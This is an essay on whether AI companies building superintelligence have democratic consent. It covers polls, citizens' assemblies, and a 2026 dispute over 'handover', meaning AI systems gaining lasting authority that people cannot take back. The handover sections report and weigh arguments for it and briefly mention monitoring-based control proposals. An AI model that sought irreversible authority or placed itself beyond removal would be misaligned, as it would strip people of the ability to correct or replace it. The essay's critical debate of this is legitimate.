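On September 4, 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accused AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent while professing respect for democracy. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) similarly argues that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build AGI at all, and that nobody has voted to build it or would.

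The best reply is that elected governments can still check AI companies, whereas nobody can check a tyrant. Congress could prohibit frontier training next month. American voters also chose a president who wants to win the AI race. Democracies often leave such choices to officials, too. For example, few members of Congress knew about the atomic bomb they were paying for.

This is a good answer to the word "tyranny", but only for Americans. A Brazilian or an Indonesian bears the same risk of extinction but can't vote for Congress. The answer is also weaker when companies help write the rules meant to check them, as Anthropic did with its draft bill.

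Companies can also defend themselves by pointing to their rivals. The writer Scott Alexander opposes asking worried employees to quit and raise the alarm. He prefers that careful companies build dangerous AI first, with as long a lead as possible, and use that lead to make it safe before less careful companies catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this looks sensible only to the people doing it. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and that the world would be worse if everyone who felt sure of their own good intentions raced for decisive power. He considers Alexander's plan almost the same in practice as crude American nationalism about AI, though much more thoughtful in tone.

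Buterin's test doesn't show that the plan would fail. If reckless companies will build superintelligence anyway, a careful leader could still save everyone's life. The emergency would excuse the leader's conduct, as a fire excuses breaking into a house to put it out, but it wouldn't give the leader any lasting right to decide what happens afterwards.

### What "democratising AI" means

AI companies often say that they are democratising the technology. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues separate four things that people mean by this:

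- **Use:** more people can use AI, for example through a free chatbot.
- **Development:** more people can build or alter AI, for example by downloading a model's weights.
- **Profits:** more people share the money, as they would under Senator Sanders's proposed fund.
- **Governance:** more people influence the decisions about what to build, who gets it and under what rules.

Of the four aims of AI democratization that Seger and colleagues distinguish, only democratic governance gives the public authority. A billion people can use a chatbot without having any say in whether its maker trains a more dangerous one. The aims can also conflict, because a public that controlled the rules might vote against publishing a model's weights, which would let more people develop AI. Seger and colleagues therefore think democratic governance should settle the trade-offs among the other three.

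Amodei says he wants this kind of governance, but mostly later. Lovely quotes a February 2026 interview in which Amodei suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do it today because legislatures are so slow. In September, Amodei told CBS that a combination of elected governments might eventually have "some kind of joint governance" over the technology, since a single government could abuse it as easily as a company could, but that this would take years. He has also said that powerful AI could arrive in 2027, so by his own estimates it may arrive before such governance is in place.

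### What the public wants

Polls are the closest thing to a vote on AI so far. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans how they felt about AI, Gallup asked them to choose between rules for AI and faster development, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, asked whether anyone should build superhuman AI. YouGov polled British adults for Control AI, another campaign group. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey about data centres.

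| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
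| YouGov, January 2025 | About 2,300 British adults | Make developers prove that AI is safe before release | 87% in favour |
| YouGov, same poll | The same adults | Outlaw AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 | Americans | A data centre in their community | 57% opposed, 14% comfortable with one nearby |

Poll results depend heavily on wording. In the British poll, support fell by 27 points when the question was about a ban instead of proving safety. Gallup's respondents overwhelmingly preferred rules to speed, yet 79% of them also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The result would probably have been much closer if the question had made them choose between rules and staying ahead of China, or had mentioned delayed cures. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI after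 a year of successful testing with people who would never accept it. Someone who opposes a local data centre may simply be worried about electricity bills, as 77% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were.

Still, no wording in these polls produced a majority for unrestricted speed. The polls offer stronger support for Lovely's claim that the public wouldn't approve the current race than for his claim that no public would ever choose AGI. Respondents also answered in seconds, without hearing the arguments, and few Americans have so far chosen a candidate mainly for their views on superintelligence.

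Citizens' assemblies are meant to fix the first problem by giving ordinary people time and evidence. They matter most when a government has tied them to a decision. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and the government held a referendum, which passed in 2018. No assembly has had comparable influence over frontier AI. The Harvard centre that published Lazar and Pascal's brief describes Engaged California as the first state-run deliberation programme in the United States and says a new law aims to make it last. However, even a permanent forum needs somebody to act on its advice.

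Companies have run their own consultations, with small effects. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for Claude. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the list it used for its products. Its current constitution has replaced that list. In 2025 OpenAI changed parts of its rules for ChatGPT's behaviour after surveying about 1,000 people around the world. Lovely thinks such exercises amount to little more than market research, because the company decides what to ask and what to do with the answers. The changes may have improved the models, but Lovely seems right about how little authority the public had, since none of these exercises let people decide whether the company should train its next model.

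### The argument over handover

In autumn 2026 the dispute turned to whether people should eventually stop deciding at all, in a handover that would deliberately give AI systems lasting authority over society's decisions. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) wrote that many people in San Francisco's AI circles regard this as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her that it wasn't his preferred future, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was at least better than everyone dying.

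The argument for handing power to an AI is that, if it were wiser and kinder than any human government, people who insisted on ruling themselves would cause deaths and suffering that it would have prevented. In an essay that Teslo discusses, Alexander wrote that he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was fully aligned. She also can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

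Ball thinks people in the industry accept handing power to AI mainly because they consider it inevitable. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported an October lecture in which he said he despised this "silent consensus". He published a version of the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He argued that if people who held the consensus view five or ten years ago had been told what today's models can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence that people adapt, but jobs can last long after AI has taken over the important decisions. Ball admitted that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human ones, many of liberalism's basic principles might have to go.

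In *Scoop*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with internal discussions, Amodei's remarks over several years, and an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic responded that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

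Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". He wrote that society should never give up its legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro reports that Amodei accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with one that completes a task from beginning to end. Axios stood by its story, and BNN Bloomberg noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

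In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He also repeats Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community favours it. That estimate deserves little weight, since she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay, and it covers the safety community rather than Anthropic. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, and suspects that the "top AI executives" who attacked him were mostly from OpenAI. Rivals certainly had a motive to attack him. Sam Altman called gradual handover a "terrible idea" that same month, while OpenAI, like Anthropic, was selling AI agents that make more and more decisions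 for their users.

### Delegating a task or giving up authority

Some of Amodei's past remarks are about giving AI tasks, while others come closer to giving it authority. He has said that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and supporters of that view compare it to letting a safer computer drive. But a passenger still chooses the destination and can stop the car, and regulators can compare millions of computer-driven trips with human ones and take the whole fleet off the road. His prediction that AI systems will lead research and give orders to human scientists goes further, though whoever funds the laboratory could still replace the AI. He came closest to describing a handover of authority in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which imagines an economy in which AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense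 to reward in people. He presented this as one possibility, perhaps using values derived from human ones. It would count as a handover if people could not change the rules when they disliked the results.

Being able to take power back from an AI is very valuable even when the AI is very good. If an AI government had only a 1% chance each year of going badly wrong, the chance of this happening at least once in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With elections every four years in which they could remove the AI, people might suffer for up to four years before correcting the mistake, but without any way to remove it they might suffer forever. Giving up the power to remove an AI would make sense only if it were almost perfect and people knew that it was.

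Besides the legal right to take power back from an AI, a society needs someone who understands the system well enough to notice a mistake, and people who can run things without it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. A parliament in that position could legally vote to switch the AI off but would be too afraid to do it.

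In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that the law was right not to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because giving up all his future choices defeats the purpose of letting him choose. A national vote for permanent rule by AI would be harder to justify than that contract, because it would also bind the minority who voted against it and everyone born later. A defender could reply that every generation makes choices its descendants can't undo, such as building cities or burning coal, but those descendants can still govern themselves.

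Mowshowitz thinks the objections to handover are sound but that no AI company has a workable alternative, because the ones he has seen would be unstable or lead to something worse. The most developed alternative he discusses comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI. Barak would use monitoring to keep people in control, and use well-behaved AI to keep badly behaved AI too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz reports that Barak expects this to fail on the current path and wants to cap the rate of progress, but doesn't know how. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability would help only if somebody enforced them. Mowshowitz concludes that the only alternative less bad than a handover is not to build superintelligence.

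He may be too pessimistic, since researchers have had little time to work on institutions for controlling such systems. But if he is right, deciding to build superintelligence would mean deciding to hand over power, so companies couldn't build it now and let the public decide later. People would have to give or refuse their consent before the training run.
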